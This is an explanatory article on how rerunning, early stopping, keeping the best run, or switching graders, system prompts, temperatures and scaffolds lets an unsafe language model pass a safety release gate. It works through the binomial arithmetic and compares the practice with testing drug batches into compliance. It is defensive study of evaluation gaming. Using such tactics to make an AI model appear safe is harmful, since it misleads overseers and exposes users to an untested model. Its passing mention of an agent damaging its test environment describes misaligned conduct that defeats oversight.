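# Optional stopping and rerunning AI safety evaluations until a model passes

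## Release thresholds and noisy safety scores

Before an AI company releases a language model, it usually runs safety evaluations, which score the model's responses to sets of test prompts, many of them requests for something harmful. Some companies use a release gate, a rule that the model may be released only if its score clears a stated threshold. A model's responses vary from run to run, and so does its score, so a developer who can retest after a bad result or choose when to stop testing has more than one chance at a favourable score. Statisticians know this problem from clinical trials as optional stopping, which means letting the results so far decide when testing ends. At a release gate, it raises the chance that an unsafe model passes by luck. The size of the increase depends on how noisy the scores are and how the gate turns a score into a pass or fail decision.

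### Release gates in practice

Companies have published different kinds of release thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* model card, a public summary of tests and results, states that the model met the required launch thresholds for child safety, which the company's expert teams had developed. xAI (2025) announced quantitative thresholds and metrics in its risk management framework. AI Lab Watch's newsletter post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the company's deployment criterion at that time, which was a dishonesty rate of less than one in two on MASK, an honesty benchmark. The post objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, but a better benchmark would still give noisy scores.

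*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by the AI evaluation organisation METR, covers twelve companies' policies. It lists capability thresholds among their components. These are levels of dangerous skill at which a model would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. The arithmetic below also applies to tests for these thresholds, with "solved the dangerous task" in place of "gave a harmful response". A company may also evaluate a single model many times. Under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the company applies its risk process to various checkpoints or versions of a model, before and after deployment.

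### Why the same model scores differently each time

A candidate is one fixed version of a model that a developer puts forward for release; any change to it makes a new candidate. Its harmful rate is the long-run share of its responses that are harmful on the kind of prompt being tested. The developer can't observe this rate directly and sees only the number of harmful responses in a run, which is one complete pass through the evaluation. That number varies from run to run.

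Part of the variation comes from how language models write. They produce text piece by piece, and at each step software draws the next piece at random from the probabilities that the model assigns. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely option, and a random seed fixes the sequence of draws. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how much this randomness affects refusals. Larsen gave four openly available models of 7 to 12 billion parameters 876 harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every response as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label across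 the 20 responses.

Those figures pool four temperatures, whereas an evaluation normally runs at one. At temperature 1, changing only the seed still flipped the label on 13% to 24% of requests. At temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely next piece of text, 5% to 12% still flipped. Larsen attributes these remaining flips to small differences in the arithmetic of graphics chips and to inconsistency in the grader. Scoring responses only as "safe" or "unsafe" also reduced the average flip rate, from 24.9% to 17.8% when partial answers counted as unsafe and to 11.4% when they counted as safe. Instability varied by subject, affecting 89% of 112 requests about copyrighted material but none of 15 about self-harm. A release test with many borderline requests will therefore give a less stable score than one with mostly clear-cut requests.

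Labels on individual requests can flip between runs without changing the total score much, because flips in opposite directions cancel. If 14 of 200 prompts draw a harmful response every time and the other 186 never do, every run yields exactly 14 harmful responses. If instead 28 prompts draw a harmful response half the time and the rest never do, the average is still 14, but the count has a standard deviation of 2.6. Larsen's percentages show that individual decisions vary between runs in models of this size, but they do not measure how much a gate's total varies. Larsen also leaves open whether larger models behave the same way.

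A safety score also depends on which prompts are chosen, since any test set is a small sample of what users might ask. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that public sets of harmful prompts typically hold only 100 to 500. They calculate that if a model complies with 75 prompts out of 150, the 95% confidence interval for its true compliance rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, even if it always responds to a given prompt the same way. When they ran one standard attack on one model, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85% depending on software details such as the formatting template and numerical precision.

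The grader is another source of noise. Reading tens of thousands of responses by hand costs too much, so developers and researchers mostly use another model instead. Beyer and colleagues compared two common graders on more than five million responses and found that their results differed by up to 25% for specific attacks. Larsen had two graders label the same 35,005 responses, and they agreed on 89.1%. A single grader can also label identical responses differently. When one of the four models returned five identical responses to a prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the grader, gave them mixed labels for 9 of 154 prompts. For another of the four models, this happened for 1 of 643 prompts.

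Google DeepMind writes that it reviews flagged content by hand because it expects its automated safety results to vary. The reviewers found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. Such review corrects real grading errors, but checking only the flagged responses can only lower the count of harmful responses, because reviewers never see the ones the grader missed.

Repeating the same prompts many times gives a better estimate of a model's underlying failure rate. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, gave four models about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories and sampled 100 responses per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at temperature 0.5 and 20 at temperature 0.8. Broadwater also ran the same prompts through a conventional evaluation with three responses each. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B scored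 nearly the same in the conventional evaluation, at 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1, but their failure rates under repeated sampling were 7.8% and 19.5%.

Sampling depth cannot explain all of the gap, which Broadwater presents as something that shallow sampling hides. Averaging three responses per prompt gives a noisier result than averaging a hundred, but does not bias it in either direction. The study's scoring scheme gives half marks to an answer that merely fails to refuse. Under that scheme, the labels from the deep version imply scores of about 0.92 and 0.88, well below the conventional version's reported scores, so something else in the two scorings must differ.

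GPT-OSS-20B failed 1.3% of the time if only plainly harmful text counts, 1.7% if answers that did not clearly refuse also count, and 7.8% if incoherent text counts too. With a limit of 5%, the model would pass unless incoherent text counted as a safety failure. A developer has to settle the definition before seeing the results, or it becomes one more thing to adjust until the model passes.

### The gate as a hypothesis test

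A release gate based on a noisy count can pass a candidate whose rate of harmful outputs is unacceptable (a false pass) or block one whose rate is acceptable (a false fail). A false fail delays the developer and costs it money, while a false pass mostly harms other people, which is the usual reason for guarding more heavily against false passes.

The standard statistical form for this kind of decision is a hypothesis test, which starts with a claim, the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the data would be improbable if the claim were true. At a release gate, the null hypothesis is that the candidate is unsafe. The developer has to produce evidence against it, and a false pass means rejecting it when it is true. The tester caps the probability of that error in advance. This cap is the error budget, which statisticians write as alpha and often set at 5%. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*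 (2026) uses the same form for a narrower decision, whether to give the user a single AI-written program or proof, and bounds the probability of release on problems that the system cannot reliably solve.

A release rule that assumes the candidate is safe, and blocks it only if the test finds a statistically significant excess of harm, limits the probability of a false fail but not of a false pass. It uses the same mathematics as a rule that requires proof of safety, but it becomes easier to satisfy as the test gets worse, because a small or noisy test seldom finds anything significant. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which an update lowers a model's score by four times the tolerated amount. The "no detected harm" rule releases the update with probability 0.558, while a rule that requires proof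 of acceptability releases it with probability 0.00083.

### A worked example: 200 prompts and a 5% limit

One example will serve throughout. A developer considers a harmful rate of 5% or more unacceptable and tests each candidate on 200 independent prompts, with one response to each. Independent here means that every run draws fresh prompts at random from a large pool and that no response affects another. (A developer who reuses the same 200 prompts gets scores that move less between runs, as the case of the 14 unvarying prompts showed, but any luck in the choice of prompts then stays in every run.)

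The plain gate compares the observed share with the limit and passes a candidate with at most 10 harmful responses, which is 5% of 200. If the candidate's true harmful rate is p, the number of harmful responses follows the binomial distribution, and the probability of passing a gate that allows at most c of them is

P(pass) = Σ C(200, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(200 − k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, c.

Here C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 200 responses are harmful, and the rest of the term is the probability of any one such arrangement. For p = 0.07 and c = 10, the eleven terms add up to 0.166, so a model that produces harmful responses 7% of the time, well over the limit, passes the plain gate in about one run in six. It passes this often because it averages 14 harmful responses per run with a standard deviation of 3.6, which puts a count of 10 barely more than one standard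 deviation below its average.

The strict gate tests the null hypothesis that the harmful rate is 5% or more, at a 5% significance level. Its limit is the largest number of harmful responses for which a model with a rate of exactly 5% would pass less than 5% of the time. At that rate, the probabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 harmful responses are 0.00004, 0.00037, 0.00193, 0.00671 and 0.01740, which sum to 0.0264. Allowing a fifth would add 0.0359 and raise the total above 0.05. The limit is therefore 4, and a model at exactly 5% passes 2.6% of the time. Models with higher rates are less likely to pass, so 2.6% is the highest chance that a model with a harmful rate of 5% or more passes a single run.

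The same formula gives the cutoff for the "no significant harm found" rule. With 200 prompts, a count must reach 16 to be significantly higher than 5%, so the rule passes any count up to 15.

| True harmful rate | Plain gate (at most 10) | Strict gate (at most 4) | "No significant harm found" (at most 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% | 94.8% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 99.7% | 62.9% | over 99.9% |
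| 3% | 96.0% | 28.1% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 58.3% | 2.6% | 95.6% |
| 7% | 16.6% | 0.1% | 67.3% |
| 10% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | 14.3% |

*Probability that a candidate passes in one run of 200 independent prompts.*

The weaker rule therefore releases a model with a 7% harmful response rate two-thirds of the time. With only 20 prompts, the rule allows 3 harmful responses, and the same model passes 95% of the time. With 20 prompts, a strict gate could not pass any model, because even a model with a rate of exactly 5% gives 20 harmless responses in 36% of runs.

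The strict gate often fails acceptable candidates, as the rows for 2% and 3% show, and a candidate with a 2% harmful rate fails 37% of the time. A developer who believes that candidate is acceptable has a legitimate reason to want another run. Much of the pressure to retest comes from gates that use too few prompts to separate acceptable models from unacceptable ones, and using more prompts reduces it. With 1,000 prompts and a limit of 35 harmful responses, a model with a harmful rate of exactly 5% passes less than 2% of the time, and a model at 2% passes more than 99% of the time.

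### What a clean result proves about rare harms

A 5% limit suits harms that are common and individually minor. For severe harms, the tolerable rate may be one in ten thousand or lower, and even a perfect score can be weak evidence that a model meets it. A model with a harmful rate of 1.5% would give 200 harmless responses out of 200 about 5% of the time, so that result supports an upper bound of 1.5% at 95% confidence. A model that produces harm once in a thousand responses would have a clean run 82% of the time.

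*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses this old observation to derive a general limit on safety testing. Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a model on purpose to find its failures. If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, its harmful response rate could still be as high as 0.57% at 95% confidence. To keep the chance of a lucky clean run to about 5%, a test needs 298 prompts to rule out a rate of 1%, and about 2,995 to rule out 0.1%. The largest of the eight widely used test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts.

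Kaur's central idea is the evidential ceiling, the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between "elevated risk" and "acceptable risk" under a given testing budget. For a run with no harmful responses, the factor is the probability of that run if the model is risky, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. With n prompts this is [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n, where p_u is the harmful response rate of the risky model and p_s that of the acceptable one. Kaur compares rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. For 520 harmless responses the factor is 0.77, which would lower the probability that the model is risky from 50% to about 44%. This evidence is weak partly because models with such similar rates are hard to tell apart by any means. If the acceptable model never produced harm, the factor would be 0.59, which is still weak.

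Suppose again that the safer model's harmful rate is half the risky model's. With a budget of at most 100,000 prompts, a clean run cannot even halve the odds that the tested model is the risky one if the risky model's rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence for such rare harms. Clean runs are more informative about common harms, a point Kaur makes against those who call benchmarks worthless. At a rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful response would.

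How much evidence a release should require depends on how much worse an unsafe release is than an unnecessary delay. Under Kaur's formula, a regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse, and who starts from even odds, needs at least 914 clean responses when the risky rate is 1%, 9,203 when it is 0.1%, and 92,096 when it is 0.01%.

These numbers assume independent prompts, but test writers often build prompts from templates, so a model that mishandles one prompt tends to mishandle others from the same template. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation among them. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, a set of 200 prompts carries about as much information as 105 independent ones. Sampling several responses to one prompt creates similar clusters. Kaur's example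 is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports 4 problem prompts out of 328 although the company sampled five responses to each, so readers can't work out the rate per response. A bound also applies only to the kind of prompt tested, and Kaur found that AdvBench and HarmBench differ measurably from ordinary user queries.

Skilled attackers can provide more evidence about a model's safety than a fixed list of prompts. If a red-teaming campaign would break a risky model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, one failed campaign provides roughly as much evidence as 4,400 passive prompts aimed at a harm with a 0.1% rate. The 90% and 10% figures are illustrative, and estimating the real ones requires trying the campaign on a model known to be dangerous. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many messages it contains, because each message depends on the replies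 to earlier ones.

All the probabilities in this section assume one run of fixed length on one candidate, with a single verdict at the end. Developers can depart from that in three ways. They can rerun the evaluation on an unchanged candidate and keep the run that passes, which matters a lot when a 7% model has a one-in-six chance of passing each time. They can inspect the results as they accumulate (each inspection is a look) and stop as soon as the running score is good enough. Or they can change the model after a failure and put the new candidate through the same evaluation and threshold as another attempt.

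## Rerunning an unchanged model until it passes

When a candidate fails the release gate, the developer can run the same evaluation on it again and hope for a better score. If one run passes with probability a, it fails with probability 1 − a, and k independent runs all fail with probability (1 − a)^k. The probability of at least one pass is therefore

P(at least one pass in k runs) = 1 − (1 − a)^k.

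The plain gate allows up to 10 harmful responses in 200. The model with a 7% harmful rate passes it in 16.6% of single runs. Its chance of passing at least once is 30.5% with two runs, 59.7% with five and 83.7% with ten. A developer who reran the evaluation until this model passed would need six runs on average, or 1,200 responses.

The strict gate, which allows 4 harmful responses, is harder to pass by luck but has the same weakness. A model with a harmful rate of exactly 5% passes it in 2.6% of single runs. With two runs, the chance of at least one pass is 5.2%, which exceeds the 5% error budget. The chance rises to 12.5% with five runs and 23.5% with ten. No limit on harmful responses stays safe under unlimited reruns, because a model with any chance of passing will eventually pass.

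### Picking the best run or pooling them all

Extra runs improve the estimate of the harmful rate if all of them are counted. False passes come from keeping the run that passed and discarding the others. Suppose five runs of the 7% model give 15, 13, 17, 10 and 14 harmful responses. The fourth run passes the plain gate at exactly 5%. A run this low is typical, since the lowest of five counts from this model averages 9.9. All five runs together contain 69 harmful responses in 1,000, or 6.9%, which is close to the true 7%.

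*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives a formula for what a developer gains by entering K versions of a model on a leaderboard and reporting only the best. The gain is the standard deviation of the score multiplied by the average value of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.16 for five draws. The standard deviation in the worked example is 3.6 responses, so the best of five runs should have about 4.2 fewer harmful responses than the average of 14, which is close to the exact figure.

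Pooling the runs removes this gain. If the developer adds up all five runs and applies the same 5% limit, the model can give at most 50 harmful responses in 1,000 and still pass. The 7% model gives 70 on average, with a standard deviation of 8.1, so it passes about 0.6% of the time, compared with 59.7% when it needs to pass only one of the five runs.

Pooling also helps developers whose models are acceptable. With 1,000 responses, the strict gate's limit becomes 38, the highest limit that a model with a true rate of exactly 5% would meet less than 5% of the time.

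| True harmful rate | One run (at most 4 in 200) | Any one of five runs (at most 4 in 200) | Five runs pooled (at most 38 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 62.9% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 28.1% | 80.8% | 94% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 12.5% | 4% |

*Probability that a candidate passes the strict gate under three ways of using the runs, with fresh prompts in every run.*

For the same 1,000 responses, the pooled gate passes more of the acceptable models and fewer of the unacceptable ones. Pooling is therefore a better option than rerunning for a developer who suspects a false fail. The pooled figures hold only if the developer decides on five runs beforehand. Someone who recalculates the total after each run and stops once it clears the limit gets several chances to pass, just as when a tester looks at the results before a run is finished.

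Discarding runs also makes a pass weaker evidence about the model. In one run, a model with a 3% harmful rate is 5.8 times as likely to pass the plain gate as the 7% model (96.0% against 16.6%). Over five runs, the 3% model almost certainly passes at least once and the 7% model has a 59.7% chance of doing so, so the ratio falls to 1.7. A regulator can't tell which ratio applies without knowing how many runs the developer made.

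Companies have selected favourable scores on public leaderboards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. The paper found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score, and it counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. Its main recommendation is to ban withdrawing scores after submission. Meta was choosing among different models, so its best scorer may have been better than the rest. But when a developer reruns one unchanged model, every run measures the same harmful rate, so the best run differs from the others only by luck.

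### When every run uses the same prompts

The k-run formula assumes that every run draws fresh prompts. Developers often reuse a fixed set, which makes the runs correlated, because a prompt that drew a harmful response in one run is likely to draw one in the next. Rerunning can then help a bad model pass only through prompts on which its behaviour varies between runs.

Suppose again that a model gives 14 harmful responses on average to a fixed set of 200 prompts. If it always fails the same 14 prompts, it never passes the plain gate, however often the developer reruns it. If it instead fails each prompt 7% of the time, runs are as independent as if the prompts were fresh, and the k-run formula holds exactly. Most prompt sets fall between these extremes.

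| How the model fails on the 200 prompts | Standard deviation between runs | Passes in one run | Passes at least once in five | Passes at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 prompts always | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 prompts always, 14 half the time | 1.9 | 2.9% | 13.5% | 25.3% |
| 28 prompts half the time | 2.6 | 9.2% | 38.4% | 62.1% |
| All 200 prompts 7% of the time | 3.6 | 16.6% | 59.7% | 83.7% |

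*Effect of reruns under the plain gate for four models that all average 14 harmful responses on the same prompts.*

The standard deviation depends on how often the model fails each prompt. If the model fails prompt i with probability p_i, the variance of the number of failures between runs is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i) over all prompts. Prompts the model always or never fails add nothing, and prompts it fails half the time add the most.

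Real models probably fall between the extremes. In Larsen's tests, most requests kept the same label when only the seed changed, but a minority changed. For all four models that Broadwater tested, a smaller share of prompts stayed free of failures under repeated sampling than in the conventional evaluation. Some prompts that look safe in a short test therefore fail occasionally, so a rerun can give a different result.

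NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency, describes the same contrast in ordinary benchmarks. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about small data tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their scores varied more from one table question to another. If both tests were equally long, a rerun would therefore change the logic score more, despite the similar averages.

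Stable scores can also mislead. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of a score into prediction variance, which comes from different answers to the same question, and data variance, which comes from the choice of questions. Rerunning a fixed set of questions shows only the prediction variance, so it can't reveal luck in the choice of questions.

Suppose that 7% of all possible prompts always draw a harmful response from the model and the rest never do. A random set of 200 prompts then has a 16.6% chance of containing 10 or fewer that draw a harmful response. The model passes every run on such a set and fails every run on any other, so rerunning leaves the chance of a false pass at 16.6%, and five passes are no better evidence than one. When any model with a 7% harmful rate is run five times on the same randomly drawn set, its chance of passing at least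 once is between 16.6% and 59.7%, which is the chance with fresh prompts in each run.

Pooling runs therefore reduces uncertainty less when every run uses the same prompts. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which sampled eight responses to each of 200 prompts from each of four versions of a model, shows algebraically that more responses per prompt reduce the noise in the responses but not the variation across prompts. Five pooled runs on the same 200 prompts give 1,000 responses, but if responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 333 independent responses under the clustering correction that Kaur uses. The developer needs new prompts to reduce the uncertainty that comes from variation across prompts. Rerunning the old prompts is enough only if the goal is to measure performance on that fixed list, as in Wang's example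 of a driving test that draws on a published list of questions.

### Reruns that also change the test

A developer can rerun an unchanged model with different evaluation settings, such as the grader, the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message), the temperature or the agent scaffold. A scaffold is software that gives the model tools, splits up its tasks or has it check its own answers. Changing these settings can shift the average result, whereas changing the random seed only changes the noise around that average. If a new setting lowered the measured harmful rate from 7% to 2%, the model would pass the plain gate on the first try 99.7% of the time.

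Scores can move by more than that. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran six leading models, as they stood in February 2026, on four safety benchmarks under four deployment configurations. The study was preregistered, meaning that Gringras filed the hypotheses and the analysis plan publicly before collecting the data, and the analysis covers 60,112 scored responses. The benchmarks measure social bias (BBQ), truthfulness (TruthfulQA), sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones (XSTest and OR-Bench). The model either answered directly or worked inside one of three scaffolds:

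- ReAct, in which the model reasons in steps and can call simple tools such as a calculator;
- a multi-agent scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticises the answer and the first copy may revise it;
- map-reduce, in which the model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately and combines the results.

Averaged over all benchmarks and models, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct, 75.0% under the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% under map-reduce. The differences for ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold fall within the 2 percentage points that Gringras had defined in advance as negligible. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1).

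Individual models' scores changed much more than the averages, and those changes matter more at a release gate because a developer releases one model at a time. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. On TruthfulQA, the six models together scored 83.5% when answering directly, 87.6% with the multi-agent scaffold and 64.2% with map-reduce. A gate that required 85% would reject the direct score and accept the multi-agent one.

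Part of the map-reduce effect comes from the form of the questions. Most of these benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. When Gringras put the options back, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. In a separate experiment on 220 matched questions, five models gave non-sycophantic answers 33.7% of the time in multiple-choice form and 53.3% in open-ended form. On BBQ, the share of safe answers rose from 94.3% to 99.2%. Gringras scored the two forms by different methods, so these gaps reflect the whole testing procedure and aren't evidence that the models behave more safely in one form.

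The choice of grader also made a large difference. An earlier version of the study detected refusals by searching for keywords, while the current version uses another model as the judge. The keyword method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For DeepSeek V3.2, it showed a drop of 14.2 points in one measure, while the model judge showed a rise of 3.6.

Instructions to the model can also move a score in a chosen direction. Telling the models to review their answers aggressively for bias lowered all six models' accuracy on BBQ by 2.3 to 22.0 points, mostly because they became too reluctant to answer questions whose answers were clear from the text. Telling them to look for misconceptions raised all six scores on TruthfulQA by 0.4 to 18.7 points. A developer who tries several prompts will often find one that raises the model's score on the benchmark.

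Temperature can also affect whether a model passes. In Broadwater's test, GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at temperature 0.8, so with a 5% limit it would fail at the lower temperature and pass at the higher one. The other three models' failure rates changed little.

Gringras's results are limited as evidence about release gates. The study tests for bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and over-refusal, but not for severe harms such as help with weapons. Gringras also built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, though the map-reduce effect is still 5.6 points when that model is excluded. The study shows how much the choice of settings can change a score, but it doesn't measure how often developers exploit this.

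A changed setting can also be a better test. If people will use the model in a particular scaffold, a developer who tested the bare model has good reason to test again in that scaffold. The developer should then rely on the new score, even if it is worse. Gringras considers testing each scaffold configuration a minimum requirement. If a gate requires a pass in every configuration planned for release, testing more configurations can only make passing harder.

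When no single setting is clearly right, a developer can choose several in advance and average the results. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* describes a simulation of Chatbot Arena in which averaging over five prompts and three judges reduced the expected gain from reporting only the best variant to 32 rating points, about 30% less than under human voting.

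### When a rerun is legitimate

A rerun is legitimate if the reason for it has nothing to do with the score and would also have led the developer to rerun a passing result. Valid reasons include a power failure in the data centre and the discovery that the test software sent the prompts to the wrong model.

Suppose a run crashes after 120 prompts with 9 harmful responses. If the developer resumes the run, the 7% model passes the plain gate only if it gives at most one more harmful response in the remaining 80 prompts, which happens 2.1% of the time. If the developer starts over, the model passes 16.6% of the time. Either rule is sound if the developer adopts it before testing and the crash was unrelated to the responses. Choosing between them after seeing the 9 harmful responses gives the model an extra chance to pass.

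Some crashes depend on the model's responses. A model that complies with a harmful request may write a longer answer and hit a time limit, and an agent may end its run by damaging the test environment. Excluding such runs would remove the behaviour the test is meant to find. The safer rule is to count a missing response as harmful unless the logs show an unrelated cause.

Gringras's study shows one way to handle such cases. Of 62,808 planned records, Gringras excluded 2,696 and reported the reasons. The largest group was 2,000 sycophancy records that Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered in place of Gemini 3 Pro, and another 66 had the wrong prompt. When the judge model failed to return a verdict, the same judge scored the response again, which settled 996 cases and left 5 to exclude. To check this re-scoring, Gringras compared old and new labels for 10,870 responses, and 98.3% agreed. Gringras kept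 multiple-choice answers that the software could not read and counted them as wrong.

The way unreadable answers are counted affects the results. Gemini 3 Pro gave more of them under ReAct than when answering directly. On the multiple-choice questions, ReAct lowered its safety score by 1.6 points if unreadable answers count as unsafe and raised it by 0.6 points if they are left out.

The study also excluded 625 empty responses, 519 of which had reached the output length limit. This exclusion would be harder to justify at a release gate, because the length of an answer may depend on what the model was writing.

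A fault in the grader justifies rescoring the saved responses, usually without generating new ones. Gringras's earlier post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, describes an error in the software that extracted multiple-choice answers, which produced a false gap of 48 points on one benchmark. The scores looked normal until Gringras read the raw responses. The post also mentions a joint exercise in late 2024 in which government AI safety bodies from the US, the UK and Singapore ran the same mathematics benchmark on the same model and got different results. They traced the difference to how each had read the model's answers and limited their length.

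Such faults are common enough that a developer will often find one by examining a failed run closely. If nobody examines the passing runs as closely, the developer corrects only the errors that counted against the model, and the false passes remain. A developer can avoid this by checking every run in the same way, or by deciding in advance which faults justify a rerun. Rules require drug manufacturers to investigate a failed test before repeating it.

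## When a failed test may be repeated: the rules for drug batches

Drug manufacturers, like AI developers, can be tempted to repeat a failed test until they get a pass. Before a manufacturer releases a batch (everything made in one production run), its laboratory tests samples against a specification, for example that tablets contain 90% to 110% of the stated dose. Results vary from test to test, so a bad batch will sometimes pass if the laboratory keeps testing. The US rules on repeating a failed test took shape in a lawsuit between the government and Barr Laboratories.

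### The Barr case

Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) criticised Barr's plants in 1989, 1991 and 1992, partly because the company did not investigate failed tests or explain its retests. The government went to court in June 1992, and Judge Alfred Wolin of the federal district court in New Jersey ruled in February 1993.

Wolin (1993), in *United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc*, found that until shortly before the hearings Barr had released batches based on selected data. When a result fell outside the specification, Barr retested and rejected the original result if the retests passed. At best, it had investigated some failures without documenting the work. By the time of the hearings, the company had a written procedure for chemical tests. The laboratory first looked for an error. If it found none, two other analysts retested the same sample. If both retests passed,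 Barr averaged the three results. It released the batch if the average also passed and took a new sample if the average failed.

The government held that a batch fails whenever a single result falls outside the specification, while Barr held that it fails only when further tests, run under a procedure fixed beforehand, confirm the first result. Wolin took a middle position that depends on the cause of the result. A result caused by a laboratory error, such as a miscalculation or a faulty instrument, is not a batch failure because it gives no information about the batch. Mistakes in production do count as failures, and so do flaws in the process itself, such as a mixing time that is too short even when followed correctly. A failing result that further testing overcomes is not a batch failure. Wolin called the government's approach extreme because a batch would fail if one tablet in a million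 gave a bad result.

Companies therefore have to look for the cause before they repeat the test. For a single failing result, Wolin required the analyst and a supervisor to check the procedure, the calculations, the notebook and the instrument, and to write down what they found. Several failing results require a full inquiry that extends beyond the laboratory. He accepted that the cause of an analyst's error often can't be found, but he still required companies to look for it.

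In a retest, the laboratory analyses more material from the sample that failed. Wolin allowed this only after an investigation had begun. If the analyst made an error, the result of a limited retest replaces the spoiled one. If the investigation finds nothing, the company needs more extensive retesting to learn whether the failing result was an anomaly. If the fault lies in production, the failing result is genuine and further tests can't improve the drug. Wolin wrote that retesting beyond that point "for purposes of testing a product into compliance" is unacceptable. "Testing into compliance" has since become the standard name for repeating a test until it passes and then disregarding the failures. The k-run formula measures the effect of this practice.

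Wolin left the number of retests to scientific judgment, but he required a written procedure that sets an end point for testing. If the results were still unsatisfactory at that point, the manufacturer had to reject the batch. He also ruled out release when only half or two-thirds of the tests on the finished product pass, which made Barr's procedure unacceptable. In a footnote, relying on an FDA inspector's testimony, he added that three passes out of four or five out of six are not enough, "but possibly 7 of 8".

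Wolin restricted resampling, which means taking new material from the batch, more tightly than retesting. He allowed it only where the official drug standards provide for it or where there is evidence that the original sample did not represent the batch. Otherwise, a company can't use a new sample to release a product that has failed both the test and the retests. He also told companies that they should generally avoid averaging, because an average of passing and failing results hides the failures. He barred them from using outlier tests, which are statistical checks for values too extreme to belong with the rest, to dismiss results of chemical analyses.

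The government asked for the recall of fifteen batches, and Wolin ordered twelve. Barr had released eight of these because a new sample passed, although the first tests and the retests had failed. In a batch of aspirin with codeine, one of the first ten tablets contained 64.8% of the stated codeine. Barr tested fifty more tablets, and all of them passed, but Wolin ordered a recall because the product had a history of uneven doses and nothing suggested that the first ten tablets were unrepresentative. He let Barr keep a batch of hydroxyzine capsules on the market although it had failed several tests, because the company had found that its analysts did not follow the protocol in two series of those tests and had investigated the other failures thoroughly.

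### FDA's current procedure

The ruling did not bind other companies, but FDA wrote much of it into its *Guide to Inspections of Pharmaceutical Quality Control Laboratories* (1993), a manual for its inspectors. The agency's current guidance for companies is *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), which covers chemical tests. Its recommendations are not binding, but the regulations behind them are.

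The laboratory investigation comes first and should start before anyone discards the prepared solutions. The supervisor discusses the method with the analyst and checks the raw data, calculations, instruments and reference materials. The laboratory can also test a specific suspicion. For example, if the same solution gives a different reading when injected into the instrument again, a temporary malfunction may have caused the first reading. Clear evidence of a laboratory error invalidates the result. An analyst who notices an error during a test, such as a spilled solution, should record it at once and not finish the test just to see the result.

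If the laboratory finds no error, the company opens a full investigation. Its quality unit, the department that approves or rejects batches, reviews production and sampling records, checks whether the problem has occurred before, and identifies other batches that the same fault may have affected. The company must complete an investigation even if it has already rejected the batch.

Retests belong to this second phase and use the same material that failed. FDA says it is often important for a different analyst, at least as experienced with the method as the first, to do some of them. The written procedure should set the maximum number of retests in advance, based on how variable the test method is, and the company should not change that number in response to the results. To go beyond the procedure, the company should first write a protocol for the extra tests that explains how it will treat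 the data, and the quality unit has to approve that protocol.

If the company identifies a laboratory error, the retest replaces the original result. Without such an error, FDA sees no scientific basis for discarding a failing result in favour of passing retests, so the company should report every result and consider them all in the release decision. A new sample is appropriate if the investigation concludes that the original was badly prepared and did not represent the batch. If the sampling method itself was inadequate, the company has to develop a new one.

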